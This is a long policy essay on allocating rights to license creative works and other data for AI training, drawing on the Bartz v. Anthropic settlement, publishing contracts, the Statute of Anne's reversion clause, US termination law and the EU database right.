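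Authors and publishers could both claim because American copyright law recognises two kinds of owner. When an author gives a publisher an exclusive licence in return for royalties, the publisher becomes the "legal" owner of the licensed right and the author remains its "beneficial" owner. For trade and university press books, the claim form's default was an even split, but either side could ask for a different share and point to the contract. Textbooks had no default split. Self-published authors, and authors who had regained their rights, could take the whole payment.

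Alsup initially postponed approval of the deal in September 2025, worried that lawyers would force it "down the throat of authors", as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* reported. The lawyers then proposed an optional even split between authors and publishers, since nobody could review every contract. He accepted it because he thought most existing agreements would probably dictate an even split anyway (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025)). His reasoning relies on what the contracts say and does not address whether authors and publishers deserve equal amounts, a question he called largely "collateral" to the piracy claim.

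When a work has several authors, an even split between the publisher and the authors leaves each author with less than the publisher. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Gets Preliminary Approval* (2025) gives an example from the allocation plan in which a university press receives $1,500 and each of three co-authors receives $500.

### The objections about the publishers' share

Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that Professor Lea Victoria Bishop, one of the objectors, argued that publishers could receive half the money or more because the claims process favoured them and burdened authors. Even if 60 per cent of the books had been claimed, she wrote, publishers might have claimed 55 per cent and authors only 5 per cent. Authors Alliance had warned earlier that publishers were more likely to know about the case and better organised to make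 claims. When the court first approved the plan, the administrator had contact details for 97 per cent of the publishers but only 66 per cent of the authors.

The plan protected authors who failed to file. If only the publisher claimed, the administrator would still send a cheque to any author it knew of. But if the author did not cash it within 18 months, the money would go to the publisher. Bishop wanted unclaimed shares to go to charity or the state, and asked the court to look at how many authors had claimed.

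The published claims rate doesn't settle her question because it counts books, and a book counts as claimed even if only its publisher filed. In NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, Anthropic's deputy general counsel said that more than 91 per cent of "authors and publishers" had claimed their share, but the rate doesn't show how many of either did.

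Martínez-Olguín overruled every objection. Some objectors had complained that the process for dividing the money left out authors' agents and that the special master, a lawyer who settles disputes over shares, would favour publishers. She replied that she had checked his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest. She found the plan fair as a whole but did not discuss Bishop's best point, which concerned what would happen to money that authors left unclaimed.

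Authors had a different grievance about registration. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time, and publishers often handle registration for their authors. One author quoted by Writer Beware lost the payment on three books because a publisher had not registered them, and the same publisher was taking half the payment on two others. Macmillan offered to compensate its authors for such failures. In September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) called on publishers in general to do the same and to give up their claims on books long out of print. The act of 1710 had the same weakness, since an author who relied on a bookseller to register a title could lose the act's penalties against infringers if the bookseller failed to do so.

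The settlement paid for piracy, which infringes the right to reproduce a book, and publishers had acquired that right. Anthropic also stated that it used none of the pirated files to train its commercial models. The even split is therefore not a precedent for a training right. Whether publishers own any part of such a right is a separate question, and most of their contracts were signed before it arose.

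### Whether a publishing contract covers training

In *AI Licensing for Authors*, the Authors Guild argues that an ordinary trade contract does not let a publisher license a book for AI training. The contract grants permission to publish the book in certain formats, and usually "subsidiary rights" to license translations, extracts and other versions for people to read. Training produces nothing for anyone to read, so it falls outside both. Trade contracts also tend to reserve to the author every right they do not mention. A publisher that wants to license a book for training therefore needs a new agreement, which the author can refuse.

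American courts have accepted a similar argument. In 2001 Random House tried to stop a start-up from selling e-books of novels it had published in print. Judge Stein, who now has the OpenAI cases, refused to block the sales, because a licence to publish the novels "in book form" probably did not include e-books. Training is much further from printing than an e-book is, so the Guild's reading of a standard trade contract is probably right. Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, notes that the five largest trade publishers have so far acted as if they agree.

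In 2024, HarperCollins asked thousands of nonfiction authors for permission to license their books to an AI company for three years at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. The author's half did not go towards paying off the advance, the sum a publisher pays up front and recovers from royalties. The AI company agreed to limit outputs to 200 consecutive words or 5 per cent of a book's text. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* praises the use of a separate agreement for each author, but the Guild objected to the equal split because it regards the publisher as an agent in such a deal.

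On that view, the publisher should get an agent's fee, plus payment for extra work such as preparing files. The Guild puts a fair author's share at 75 to 85 per cent for most deals. The author would receive $3,750 to $4,250 of a $5,000 licence fee, compared with $2,500 under the HarperCollins terms. Some academic presses were offering authors 25 per cent, or $1,250 of the same fee.

Publishers have a reasonable case for more than an agent's fee. Training involves copying the whole text, and an exclusive licence to reproduce a book can cover that, depending on its wording. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* describes the publisher as the legal owner in most cases. Publishers also paid for the editing and bore the losses on books that failed. Developers want thousands of clean files with reliable metadata from one seller, which few authors could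 organise themselves.

The argument about past investment is the weakest of these, at least for older books. A publisher that bought a manuscript in 1995 based its price on expected sales to readers, not on training fees. For the same reason, Parliament's treatment of existing books in 1710 helps publishers less than it seems to. The booksellers who received the twenty-one-year term had already paid for the right to print, and the act covered printing. For new books, a publisher can say that it will pay larger advances if it expects income from licences. That may be true, but the larger advances would need to appear in the contract.

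Assembling files deserves payment regardless of who owns the right. An author's share of around three-quarters looks defensible for older trade books, though the exact figure depends on what the publisher does. For new books, authors and publishers can bargain, provided authors are free to keep the training right and sell only the publishing rights. If authors lack the bargaining power to do that, limits on assignment should address the problem.

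### The academic deals

Academic publishers often don't need authors' permission to license their work for AI training, because they make authors assign the entire copyright. In 2024 Taylor & Francis gave Microsoft non-exclusive access to texts for an initial $10 million, with further payments over three years. Wiley earned $23 million and $21 million from its first two AI projects. The Authors Guild (2024) complained that, as far as it knew, neither publisher had consulted or paid its authors.

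The Guild argued then that a clause covering technologies "now or hereafter known" extends only to new ways of publishing. That is plausible for a licence, but an owner of the whole copyright does not need such a clause. In its guidance on licensing, the Guild accepts that academics who have signed everything away legally keep only the rights they specified, and it makes an ethical argument instead.

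In August 2025, Bloomsbury instead invited authors to opt in to future AI licences for their older academic and professional books, before it had a final deal with a technology company. Hershberger (2025) reported in *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing* that authors would receive a 20 per cent royalty. Authors therefore gain a veto over training but a much smaller share than they get under the *Bartz* settlement. Bloomsbury stands to receive about $21 million from that settlement, before costs, for its half share in 14,087 titles.

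The market has grown unevenly since then. The UK's Publishers Association expects every major British academic publisher to be licensing for AI by the end of 2026, according to a report covered by Library Learning Space (2026). A policy director at the Guild told NPR that deals for American trade authors are "still rare" because the big developers are all fighting lawsuits over training. Ownership of rights probably also explains part of the difference. An academic publisher can license thousands of books with one signature, while a trade publisher has to write to thousands of authors.

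Developers can also scan printed books instead of licensing e-books. In court documents, plaintiffs accuse Apple of scanning more printed books after it found this cheaper than licensing (The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training*). If scanning is lawful, the price of a licence cannot rise far above the cost of buying a used paperback and scanning it, unless the publisher supplies something better than the printed text.

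For academic work, consent may matter more than the fee. Universities pay most academic authors, who write articles and chapters for readers and reputation, so a few dollars from Microsoft will not encourage much new scholarship. Reopening every copyright assignment would create a lot of paperwork for small sums. A legislature could instead keep existing assignments in force but require publishers to tell authors about AI deals and let them opt out.

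### Employees and co-authors

In the United States, a newspaper holds the copyright in articles its staff reporters write for the job. The law treats the newspaper as the author, so a rule that gives the training right "to authors" gives it to the newspaper rather than the reporter. Freelance writers usually start out with the copyright and may have licensed only one use of an article.

Keeping the employer as first holder makes sense for most staff work. The employer has already paid for the writing, and a developer that wants a newspaper's archive can deal with one owner. But reporters accepted their salaries before their articles could train a system that competes with them. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive offers a compromise. It gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their publications, but they must pay journalists an "appropriate share" of the revenue.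 That phrase is vague, so a drafter who borrowed it should name a percentage or leave the share to collective bargaining.

Co-authors need a rule for when they disagree about licensing. By default, American law lets any co-author grant a non-exclusive licence for a joint work without the others' consent, as long as they all share the proceeds. In the *Bartz* settlement, by contrast, one owner who opted out removed the whole book. If the American default applied to training, a co-author's refusal would have almost no effect, since a developer would need only one willing co-author. Requiring everyone's consent could make a handbook with forty contributors impossible to license. For collections, the simplest answer is to let each contributor withdraw their own chapter. A novel by two people can't be divided that way, so giving each a veto seems fair.

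### Forum posts

Forum users can lose control of their posts through the terms of use, which they must accept in order to post and which almost nobody reads. Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Some users deleted or defaced their answers in protest, but the site restored the answers and suspended accounts. Those users owned the copyright in their answers, but they had already granted an irrevocable licence.

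Platforms have less legal control than their contracts suggest. In 2024 Judge Alsup dismissed a lawsuit by X (formerly Twitter) against Bright Data, which collects public web pages and sells the data. He held that X could not use its terms of service to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. A statute that made platforms the first holders would give them the control he refused X. This would closely resemble the Stationers' arrangement, in which a company owned what outsiders wrote because it controlled where they had to publish.

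Paying each user would not achieve much either. Reddit had about 73 million daily users when it reported its $203 million in contracts, so dividing the money equally would give each of them less than three dollars over the contracts' two- to three-year terms. A better rule would require platforms to get separate consent before selling posts for training, through a setting that users can change for future sales. It could also require platforms that sell to offer the same terms to every developer, which would stop a large one from buying sole access. The rule would not cover the votes, clicks and ratings that platforms also collect, or the judgments of paid annotators, since copyright does not protect most of that material.

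### Individual holding or collective licensing

The *Bartz* settlement gives a rough idea of what it costs to pay owners one by one. Judge Martínez-Olguín set aside $18.2 million for administration, about $38 for each listed book. That is a small part of the settlement's $3,100 per book, but almost four times a training fee of ten dollars. Owners of photographs and blog posts would also be harder to trace than the owners of these books, which were registered and had identifiable publishers.

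Collective licensing spreads the cost through a collecting society, which charges the developer one fee and divides the money among rights holders by a formula. Music and photocopying have been licensed this way for decades, and 250 British publishers have joined a collective scheme for AI (Self-Publishing Advice's *BISG Launches 2026 AI Survey*). A society can usually license only its members' works, but in the Nordic countries one that represents enough creators in a field can also license the work of non-members, if they can opt out. For AI training, this would do much to solve the problem of scattered owners, though a society in one country would still struggle to find and pay people in another.

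Individual licences remain better for valuable works. A bestselling novelist may want to refuse training altogether, or to allow it but forbid sequels, and a standard licence cannot meet every such demand. The two systems can coexist if creators can withdraw their work from the collective licence and negotiate alone. The society would then mainly represent creators whose works are worth too little to license separately, and who are also the least able to monitor it.

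That makes the society's constitution important, because the Stationers' Company was also a collective body and publishers ran it for themselves. In Germany, the collecting society VG Wort gave publishers a fixed share, generally half, of money from uses such as photocopying, until the Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that VG Wort could not pay them a flat share of money that belonged to authors. Parliament later restored a publishers' share but guaranteed authors at least two-thirds. A training scheme could adopt that guarantee and give creators at least half the votes on the society's board.

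Authors' unclaimed money should also not go to publishers. A publisher usually has the best chance of finding its authors, but if it receives whatever they fail to collect, it has an incentive not to look for them. Holding the money for several years and then spending it on grants for new writing would remove that incentive, and would be closer to the purpose Parliament wrote into the preamble in 1710.

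## Preventing creators from having to sign the right away

Making creators the first holders of a training right would achieve little if publishers could demand it from them in the publishing contract. After 1710, most authors sold their right to a bookseller along with the manuscript. Section 11, a reversion clause added by the Lords, returned the right to authors for a second fourteen years if they were still alive, but hardly anyone gained from it, and Parliament abolished it in 1814. Later legislatures tried stronger reversion clauses, and a few worked.

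The idea had critics before it became law. Bently and Ginsburg's *The Sole Right . . . Shall Return to the Authors* quotes an imaginary conversation that a London paper, *The Observator*, printed in February 1710, two months before the Lords acted. One speaker wants books to return to their authors because nobody can foresee a book's sales when the author sells it. The other replies that booksellers will pay less for a shorter right, and will print so many copies before it ends that the author gets back something almost worthless. A developer with a short training licence could do the same by training on everything before the licence ran out.

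### What authors signed

Historians usually attribute the clause's failure to authors continuing to sell their books outright. Bently and Ginsburg checked this against more than 300 documents between British authors and publishers. About two thirds are receipts for money and about a quarter are formal assignments. Most of those that transfer the copy do so "for ever", but a significant number give no duration, and some of the documents don't mention the copy at all. Outright sale was therefore common but not universal.

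Only three of the documents from before 1774 refer to the second term, all of them contracts between the poet Alexander Pope and the bookseller Bernard Lintot. In the most explicit, from 1717, Pope sold Lintot both terms as far as the law allowed. He also promised not to sell the second term to anyone else, and to hand it over if he was alive when it began. Another bookseller, John Watts, often had authors sell their work for ever, despite "any Law or Statute to the contrary". John Gay signed a similar clause for *The Beggar's Opera*. Section 11 was the only law such a clause can have been meant to override.

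Bently and Ginsburg found four authors who seem to have made use of the clause. The most successful was Adam Smith, who published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776 under a profit-sharing deal. Twelve years later his publishers bought the copyright for £300, and in April 1790, with the first term about to end, they paid him another £300 for the second. Samuel Johnson turned down £200 for the second term of his *Lives of the Poets*, calling the term a "nest egg for old age", but he died the next year, so it never began. The jurist William Blackstone transferred his second term to one of his existing publishers, apparently for no extra money. Pope sued Lintot's son over *The Dunciad*, and the son probably conceded.

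The surviving papers come mainly from successful authors, who had the most to gain, so four is a very small number. Contracts were only part of the reason. Most books had stopped selling after fourteen years, and many authors had died. A revised edition had its own new copyright, so an author whose publisher had bought the revisions got back only the old text. Some authors preferred a lump sum. The poet James Beattie advised a friend to "sell your manuscript finally for a sum of money".

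### The courts and the booksellers' truce

Section 11 left open whether an author could sell the second term before it began. The Court of Chancery first ruled on this in 1765, in a case about Edward Young's poem *Night-Thoughts*. Young had sold the poem in the 1740s and was still alive. A bookseller named Taylor, who had sold Scottish reprints, argued that the right had gone back to Young, so the publishers could not sue. The court ruled for the publishers and banned Taylor's sales for the rest of both terms. Nobody published a report of the case, and lawyers soon forgot it. In 1783 a senior barrister advised a firm of music publishers that an author might be entitled to the second term "even against his own Act".

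*Carnan v. Bowles* decided in 1786 that an author could sell the second term of copyright along with the first. Daniel Paterson, who worked for the army's quartermaster general, had compiled a guide to Britain's roads and sold it in 1771 for £50 and 300 copies. As the first fourteen-year term ran out, a map seller offered him more than £263 for an illustrated version, and the first publisher sued. The judge, Lord Kenyon, held that Paterson had sold his "interest" in the book, which included the second term. If Paterson had meant to sell only the first, "he should have said so". Lawyers later read the case more narrowly, as requiring a contract to show an intention to transfer the second term. On either reading, a bookseller could get both terms at the start by making that intention clear in the contract.

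The Lords had made the right easy to sign away, because they gave it to authors as a second piece of property, and owners can normally sell their property in advance. To protect authors from their own contracts, Parliament would have had to add a rule limiting what they could sign. It already limited loan contracts by capping the interest a lender could charge.

Getting the right back gives an author bargaining power only if a rival of the original buyer is willing to bid for it. The leading London booksellers had an understanding that they would not print one another's titles after the statutory right ended, and they shunned anyone who broke it. When the House of Lords rejected perpetual copyright in 1774, the philosopher David Hume thought the trade could carry on as before by "a tacite Convention".

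### The ten-year cap and the end of reversion

A bill of 1737 tried to regulate the contracts themselves. It would have barred authors from assigning their rights for more than ten years at a time, except by will, and voided any promise to renew made before the ten years were up. The drafters gave two reasons that apply equally well to training data. The worth of a book often becomes clear only long after publication, and authors "who are in Necessity" may sell before then. Booksellers did not want to renegotiate every ten years, and the bill did not pass. Under a milder German rule in force since 2017, an author who sold an exclusive right for a flat fee can, with some exceptions, license the work to others after ten years.

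Johnson suggested a compromise in 1774. An author could first sell the right for fourteen years, because a shorter period "would not procure a sufficient price". After that, the author could sell it for only seven years at a time, since by then everyone would know what the book was worth.

*Commentary on Copyright Act 1814* (Deazley, 2008) traces Parliament's decision to end reversion to a quarrel about library deposit. The universities wanted their free copies, and their supporters offered the booksellers a single term of 28 years in return. An 1808 bill would have combined that offer with a clause returning rights in existing books to their authors, even if old contracts had signed those rights away in general terms, but the Commons dropped the clause in committee.

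A select committee took up the subject again in 1813. Its witnesses were booksellers, printers, a clergyman and Sharon Turner, the booksellers' solicitor. Turner told the chairman that a ban on selling the second term early would not benefit authors. The poet Robert Southey had just told a friend in Parliament that he would prefer a limit on the right of sale, but the committee did not call him. The act of 1814 merged the two terms into one, which an author could sell in full.

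### The British return of 1911

Reversion came back in 1911, when Britain extended copyright to fifty years after the author's death. Authors could no longer sign away the last 25 of those years. This closed the gap that *Carnan* had exposed, but the right now returned so late that few works still earned money. It also went to the author's estate, which the executors had usually wound up long before. From the same date, any publisher could reprint the book for a 10 per cent royalty, so nobody would pay the heirs more than that. Britain repealed the rule for later works in 1956.

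The 1911 rule did work for the family of Solomon Linda, a South African musician who recorded the song "Mbube" in 1939. He sold the copyright in 1952 for ten shillings, and the melody later became "The Lion Sleeps Tonight". He died poor in 1962, and his widow and daughters signed further papers giving up any rights they might acquire. Decades later a lawyer remembered the rule, which still covered the song. No signature could override it, and it returned the right to the estate rather than directly to the family, so an executor could claim the right despite the papers they had signed. The estate sued Disney, which had used the song in *The Lion King*, and the settlement included royalties from around the world. The family needed an unusually good lawyer and government money to use the rule.

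### American termination after 35 years

The United States copied the two terms in 1790 and had the same problem for longer. *US Termination Rights* (Yuvaraj and Giblin 2025) describes how publishers routinely took both terms at the start. The Supreme Court approved the practice in 1943, in a case about the song "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling". One of the song's lyricists, George Graff, needed money and had sold the second terms of 70 songs for $1,600, or about $23 a song. Justice Felix Frankfurter held Graff to the sale because he did not want the law to treat authors as "wards".

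Frankfurter was right that a ban on selling the second term early would have taken away something Graff could sell when he needed money. But when Congress was preparing a new law and the Copyright Office proposed returning rights automatically after 25 years, authors strongly supported a protection they could not sign away. Irwin Karp, who represented them, explained that publishers all offered the same basic terms, so no author could negotiate a shorter grant on their own. His explanation is a good answer to Frankfurter wherever creators have to sign standard contracts.

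In 1976 Congress compromised by letting an author, or certain heirs, cancel a transfer after 35 years, "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". They must serve notice between two and ten years ahead and record it with the Copyright Office. This is easy to get wrong. Daniel DeCarlo, who drew for Archie Comics, counted the 35 years from publication instead of from his contracts, and a court threw out his notices. Works "made for hire" are exempt, so record companies routinely describe albums that way in their contracts. A training right would need a narrower exemption, covering only work by actual employees. The right would also have to apply whichever country's law the contract names. In 2016 an English judge held that members of Duran Duran had broken their English contract by using the American right to cancel.

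*How Big is Copyright's Second Bite* (Buccafusco et al., 2026) collected every termination notice from 1978 to 2021 and counted more than 150,000 terminations, a small share of the transfers authors could have cancelled. Most involved highly successful authors, who became richer, so the law probably isn't helping the poorer authors it was meant for. Buccafusco et al. would prefer to impose a cost on publishers, studios and platforms that hold works without using them, so that more of those works return to their authors.

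The delay explains some of this pattern, because after 35 years few works except famous ones are worth reclaiming. The notices also leave out authors and heirs who used the threat of termination to get a better deal. In 1983 the son of A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, agreed not to terminate in exchange for new terms, which brought a family trust an estimated gain of hundreds of millions of dollars. But the Milnes were already well off, so cases like theirs would not change the finding about who benefits. The 35-year wait alone rules out the American model for AI training, because a creator who signed a training contract today could not cancel it until 2061.

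### Television producers and the Terms of Trade

Britain's most successful remedy limited what a buyer could demand in the original contract. Public service broadcasters such as the BBC and Channel 4 used to require independent producers to hand over nearly all rights in a programme, then often did nothing to sell it abroad. Since 2004 they have had to follow codes, called the Terms of Trade, that the regulator, Ofcom, must approve. Producers now keep the foreign and other secondary rights and share the proceeds with the broadcaster.

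International income from British television rights grew by an average of 22 per cent a year from 2004 to 2008, and by about 7 per cent a year after that. Total television revenue rose from £1.5 billion to more than £2.6 billion in thirteen years. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway as foreign demand grew. Still, the codes covered exactly the rights that broadcasters had left unsold, and producers had a strong incentive to sell them.

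The codes also had practical advantages over reversion. Producers did not have to wait decades or serve a notice, and the regulator had only a handful of broadcasters to watch. But the producers were companies with the staff to find foreign buyers, and the codes do not guarantee that a programme's writers get any of the money, so the codes are a less useful model for individual creators. A regulator could still require large publishers, record companies and platforms to leave the training right out of their standard contracts.

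### Would a new right just pass to the intermediaries?

In *Copyright won't solve creators' Generative AI problem*, a 2023 essay in Amazing Stories, the novelist Cory Doctorow argues against creating a training right at all. He compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, which the bullies will also take. He argues that copyright has grown for forty years while creators' share of the profits has shrunk, because a few large companies control access to audiences. When the music industry began to require licences for sampling (reusing part of a recording in a new one), the big record companies made musicians sign over the sampling rights.

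Companies were already asking voice actors to sign away the right to train AI models on their voices before any law had created such a right. These clauses serve the same purpose as those John Watts used in the 1720s. If creators could freely assign a training right, they would probably sign it away, as authors did with the Statute of Anne's second term.

But Doctorow also reports that unionised voice actors were getting the clauses removed, even from contracts they had already signed. His objection is therefore weaker against a right that creators cannot sell in advance, or one that a union or regulator defends for them. Linda's heirs had the first kind of protection, and British television producers had the second. Smith had neither, but his publishers still wanted the book and believed they needed his signature.

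Market power would still affect the price. A publisher that cannot take the training right may offer a smaller advance for the book, as *The Observator* predicted. The size of the reduction depends on when the creator gets the right back. For a buyer who expects a return of 8 per cent a year, $1,000 due in 35 years is worth about $68 today, while $1,000 due in three years is worth about $794. Termination after 35 years, as in American law, should therefore barely reduce the advance, but a three-year limit could reduce it a lot.

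### Why a training licence is hard to end

When a printing licence ends, the publisher stops printing and sells off its stock. Training is harder to undo. Training on a novel changes many weights slightly, and those weights also hold what the model learned from other texts, so the developer can't delete the novel separately. The dependable way to remove it is to train the model again without it. If the training run cost $100 million and the novel's licence cost $5,000, retraining would cost 20,000 times the licence fee.

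Machine unlearning methods adjust the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen a text, and they take less computation than retraining. It is difficult to prove that nothing of the text remains, and the adjustment can damage the model's other abilities. A filter can stop a model from quoting the text at length, but it leaves the weights unchanged. If the model is open-weight, the developer cannot change the copies on other people's computers.

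A time limit on the licence can still give creators some control, because developers keep replacing their models. A creator whose licence has ended could refuse permission to train the next one. But the law would have to define training broadly, because a developer can carry over much of what an old model learned without copying the work again, either by starting the new model from the old one's weights or by training it on the old one's outputs (distillation).

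Under American termination law, if a novelist cancels a film company's licence, the company can keep showing the film it has already made, on the terms of the old contract, but cannot make another. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could keep running its existing model and would keep paying for it, but would need new permission to train a successor.

### Four ways to draft the right

Suppose a translator needs $5,000 this month, and a company offers her that amount for the permanent right to train AI on her books. Her position is much like Graff's, and each possible rule would affect her differently.

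The law could forbid the translator to assign her right at all, but this would change very little unless the law also limited licences. German authors cannot assign their copyright during their lifetimes, but they can grant an exclusive licence for the copyright's full term, which is nearly as good for the buyer. The translator would sign such a licence, take the $5,000 and have no say over later models.

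The law could cap licences at three years, the length HarperCollins offered its authors in 2024, and cancel any advance promise to renew, as the 1737 bill would have done. If the company could keep using the model after the licence ended without paying again, it might still pay her close to $5,000, because one training run gives it most of what it wants. The cap would then hardly protect her. If the company had to stop using the model or pay again, she would have more control later, but the three-year licence would be worth only about a fifth of the permanent price, or roughly $1,000, assuming her books stayed equally useful and the buyer wanted the same 8 per cent return.

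A rule that forced the company to withdraw the model would also go too far. Thousands of licences would end at different times, and any one creator could threaten to shut down a product that millions of people use. The American film rule is a better way to end a licence.

A creator could sell the right for longer, say ten years, and get it back automatically at the end without serving notice. This would keep her from repeating DeCarlo's mistake. It would also help creators who have never heard of the rule, just as most American authors with a right to terminate have probably never heard of theirs. The law would have to void any advance sale of the returned right, or a buyer could get both periods at once. The main drawback is that rights would also return to people nobody can find. A collecting society could license those works until the owners came forward.

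An author could sell permission to train on any terms she liked, but the developer would also owe her a share of its revenue for as long as it used a model trained on her books, and she could not waive that share. European law has had a similar rule for the rental of films and recordings since 1992. Authors and performers who transfer the rental right keep a claim to fair payment that they cannot give up. Britain's version is weaker because a single payment at the time of the transfer can count as fair. A training law should require the developer to keep paying, and to pay the creator's collecting society rather than her publisher.

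This rule is the best suited to a model that cannot unlearn a work, because nobody has to remove anything. It would be the best basis for a training right, combined with short non-exclusive licences for creators who want to be able to refuse the next model. It would help the translator least this month, because she would be paid slowly and could not sell her claim to the money. Her collecting society could lend her part of the payments she is expected to receive over the next year or two. If her books earned less than expected, the society should bear the loss, as a publisher does when a book fails to earn back its advance.

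## Allocating control over data that is not creative expression

Reversion and an unwaivable right to payment both require an author to protect, and much training data has none. The act of 1710 avoided this problem because it covered "books" and did not require creativity. Lord Kenyon treated Daniel Paterson's guide to Britain's roads as property, although it consisted largely of places and distances. British courts and many American ones continued to protect such compilations because of the labour that went into them. The US Supreme Court rejected that basis for protection in 1991 in Feist v. Rural, a case about a Kansas telephone directory.

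### Why effort alone earns no copyright

*Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), decided by the United States Supreme Court, was a dispute between two publishers of free telephone directories funded by advertising. Rural was the only telephone company in its area. State rules required it to publish a directory, and it collected names and towns from people applying for telephone service. Feist wanted to cover 11 companies' areas in one book and offered to pay each company for its listings. Only Rural refused, and the trial court later found that it hoped to extend its telephone monopoly into advertising. Feist used Rural's listings anyway. Its staff checked thousands of them and usually added a street address, but 1,309 of Feist's 46,878 entries were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fake listings that Rural had planted to catch copiers.

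Rural lost because copyright requires originality, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor defined as independent creation with at least a little creativity. Facts fail this test because even the first person to report a fact has only discovered it. Census takers, for example, in a sense copy their figures from the world around them. A compiler's selection or arrangement of facts can still be original, but Rural had simply listed all its subscribers in alphabetical order.

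Some lower courts had followed a theory called "sweat of the brow", under which copyright rewarded the work of collecting. In 1922 one court reasoned that a man who walks through a town noting down residents' names, occupations and street numbers is the author of what he collects. Under this theory, a rival had to walk the same streets to collect the same facts. Justice O'Connor thought this wasteful, and wrote that copyright "rewards originality, not effort". She also held that the Constitution requires originality, so Congress cannot use its copyright power to revive the theory.

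The ruling lets competitors copy published facts, but it does not require anyone to publish them. Rural had to publish its directory, whereas a company that keeps data on its own servers can shut others out with passwords, contracts and trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For most of the data discussed below, the freedom to copy is therefore of little use without access.

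### Five kinds of data

In 1710, Parliament could assume that a new book had an author and wording of its own, that printing made it public, and that a writer or bookseller might not have written or published it if anyone could reprint it the next week. The table shows whether these four assumptions hold for five things that developers use.

| Data, with an example | Author? | Expression? | Publication? | Too little of it without an exclusive right? |
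|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and public records: the date and outcome of a court case | No | No | Usually | No, officials record them anyway |
| Sensor readings: a car's log of braking on an icy road | No | No | Rarely | Seldom, since most are a by-product |
| User logs: which search result a person clicked | No | No | Almost never | No, the service records them to run itself |
| Paid ratings: a worker marks one of two chatbot answers as better | Arguably | Hardly any in a single mark | Rarely | No, the buyer pays at once |
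| Data from other models: exercises that a chatbot wrote | No human one | It reads like expression | Sometimes | No, it is very cheap |

The line between creative expression and other data is not always clear. A court's decision is a fact, but an editor's summary of it can be an expressive work, as the court held in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. A click is not expression, but a long and inventive chatbot prompt may be.

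The Statute of Anne's model fits user logs worst, because publishing them can do harm. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Companies have kept such logs private ever since. If a term of control began at publication, as it did for new books under the statute, it would never begin for these logs.

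Paid ratings are the hardest case under *Feist*, because a rating does not exist until somebody makes it. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a price guide's estimates of rare coin values were original because they took judgment. A company could argue the same about a large set of careful ratings, but choosing between two answers leaves very little room for creativity. Any copyright would normally belong to the company under the worker's contract. Some annotators also write entire example answers, which are ordinary expressive works.

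Data generated by other models, often called synthetic data, can be cheap. In 2023 researchers at Stanford had an OpenAI model write 52,000 exercises with answers for less than $500, about a cent each, and trained a small model called Alpaca on them. American copyright requires a human author, so generating text with a model does not by itself give anyone copyright in it. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to build competing models with its outputs, but those terms don't bind someone who finds the exercises online and never accepted them. If an exercise reproduces a passage from a novel, the novelist's copyright still applies to that passage.

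### The European database right

The European Union gives database investors some of the protection that *Feist* denied Rural. Under a 1996 directive, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from taking or republishing a substantial part of it. This right first belongs to the "maker", the person or company that takes the initiative and the financial risk. Employees who type in the entries get no share of it. Only European makers qualify, and the right lasts 15 years.

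The European Court of Justice sharply narrowed the EU database right in 2004. The British Horseracing Board spent about £4 million a year on a database that included the runners in each race, and the bookmaker William Hill used some of this information for online betting. The court ruled that, to count toward protection, the money had to go into seeking out information that already existed. Drawing up the list of runners created new information, so the money spent on it did not count. Hugenholtz (2017), in *Data Property*, finds the line between creating and obtaining data far from clear. An English court later held that recording a goal in a football match is observation, while drawing up the fixture list creates new data.

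The distinction produces odd results for AI. A company that gathers existing photographs and their captions from thousands of places probably has a protected database, but a search engine's click log probably isn't one, because it is a by-product of the search engine's main business. Hugenholtz thinks radar or satellite readings would count as observed data, and he classes machine-generated synthetic data as created. Paid ratings are probably created data too, although money spent on checking them might count towards protection. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a motorway company's claim to its toll records, even though they looked very much like a by-product.

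Updating a database can extend its 15 years of protection. If a substantial change to the contents amounts to a substantial new investment, the resulting database gets its own term. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* quotes this rule in discussing whether weights might qualify. A map company that finished a database in 2010 would have protection until the end of 2025. A major revision in 2020 would protect the revised version until the end of 2035, and another in 2030 until the end of 2045. An adviser to the European Court of Justice argued in 2004 that the new term covers the whole database, including unchanged entries, but the court did not decide the point. Revised books also earned new copyrights after 1710, though copies of the old edition survived and anyone could reprint it when its term ended. But if a database's owner overwrites it every night, there is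 no old version left to copy.

### Did it produce more databases?

The European Commission has evaluated the sui generis database right twice. In 2005 it found "no proven impact" on the production of databases. Between 2002 and 2004, Europe's share of the databases in a leading commercial directory had fallen from 33 to 24 per cent, while the share of the United States, which had no such right, had risen from 62 to 72 per cent. The Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018) extended the count to 2013, when the directory listed 4,684 European databases and 14,604 American ones. Europe had stopped falling further behind but had not closed the gap, and the Commission again found no evidence that the right had significantly helped.

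These figures are weak evidence of failure. A directory entry can be a giant archive or a small list, and American companies had other advantages, such as a large market in one language. Better figures do not exist partly because nobody has to register a database to protect it. About half the owners who answered a public consultation thought the right encouraged investment or production, but most owners in a separate survey said it had not influenced their own decisions. COMMUNIA's *Database Directive Study* (2018), from a group that campaigns for the public domain, highlights the consultants' conclusion that the effect on investment was "unproven and still highly contested". Still, the right's defenders had more than twenty years to produce a clear example of the investment it was meant to attract.

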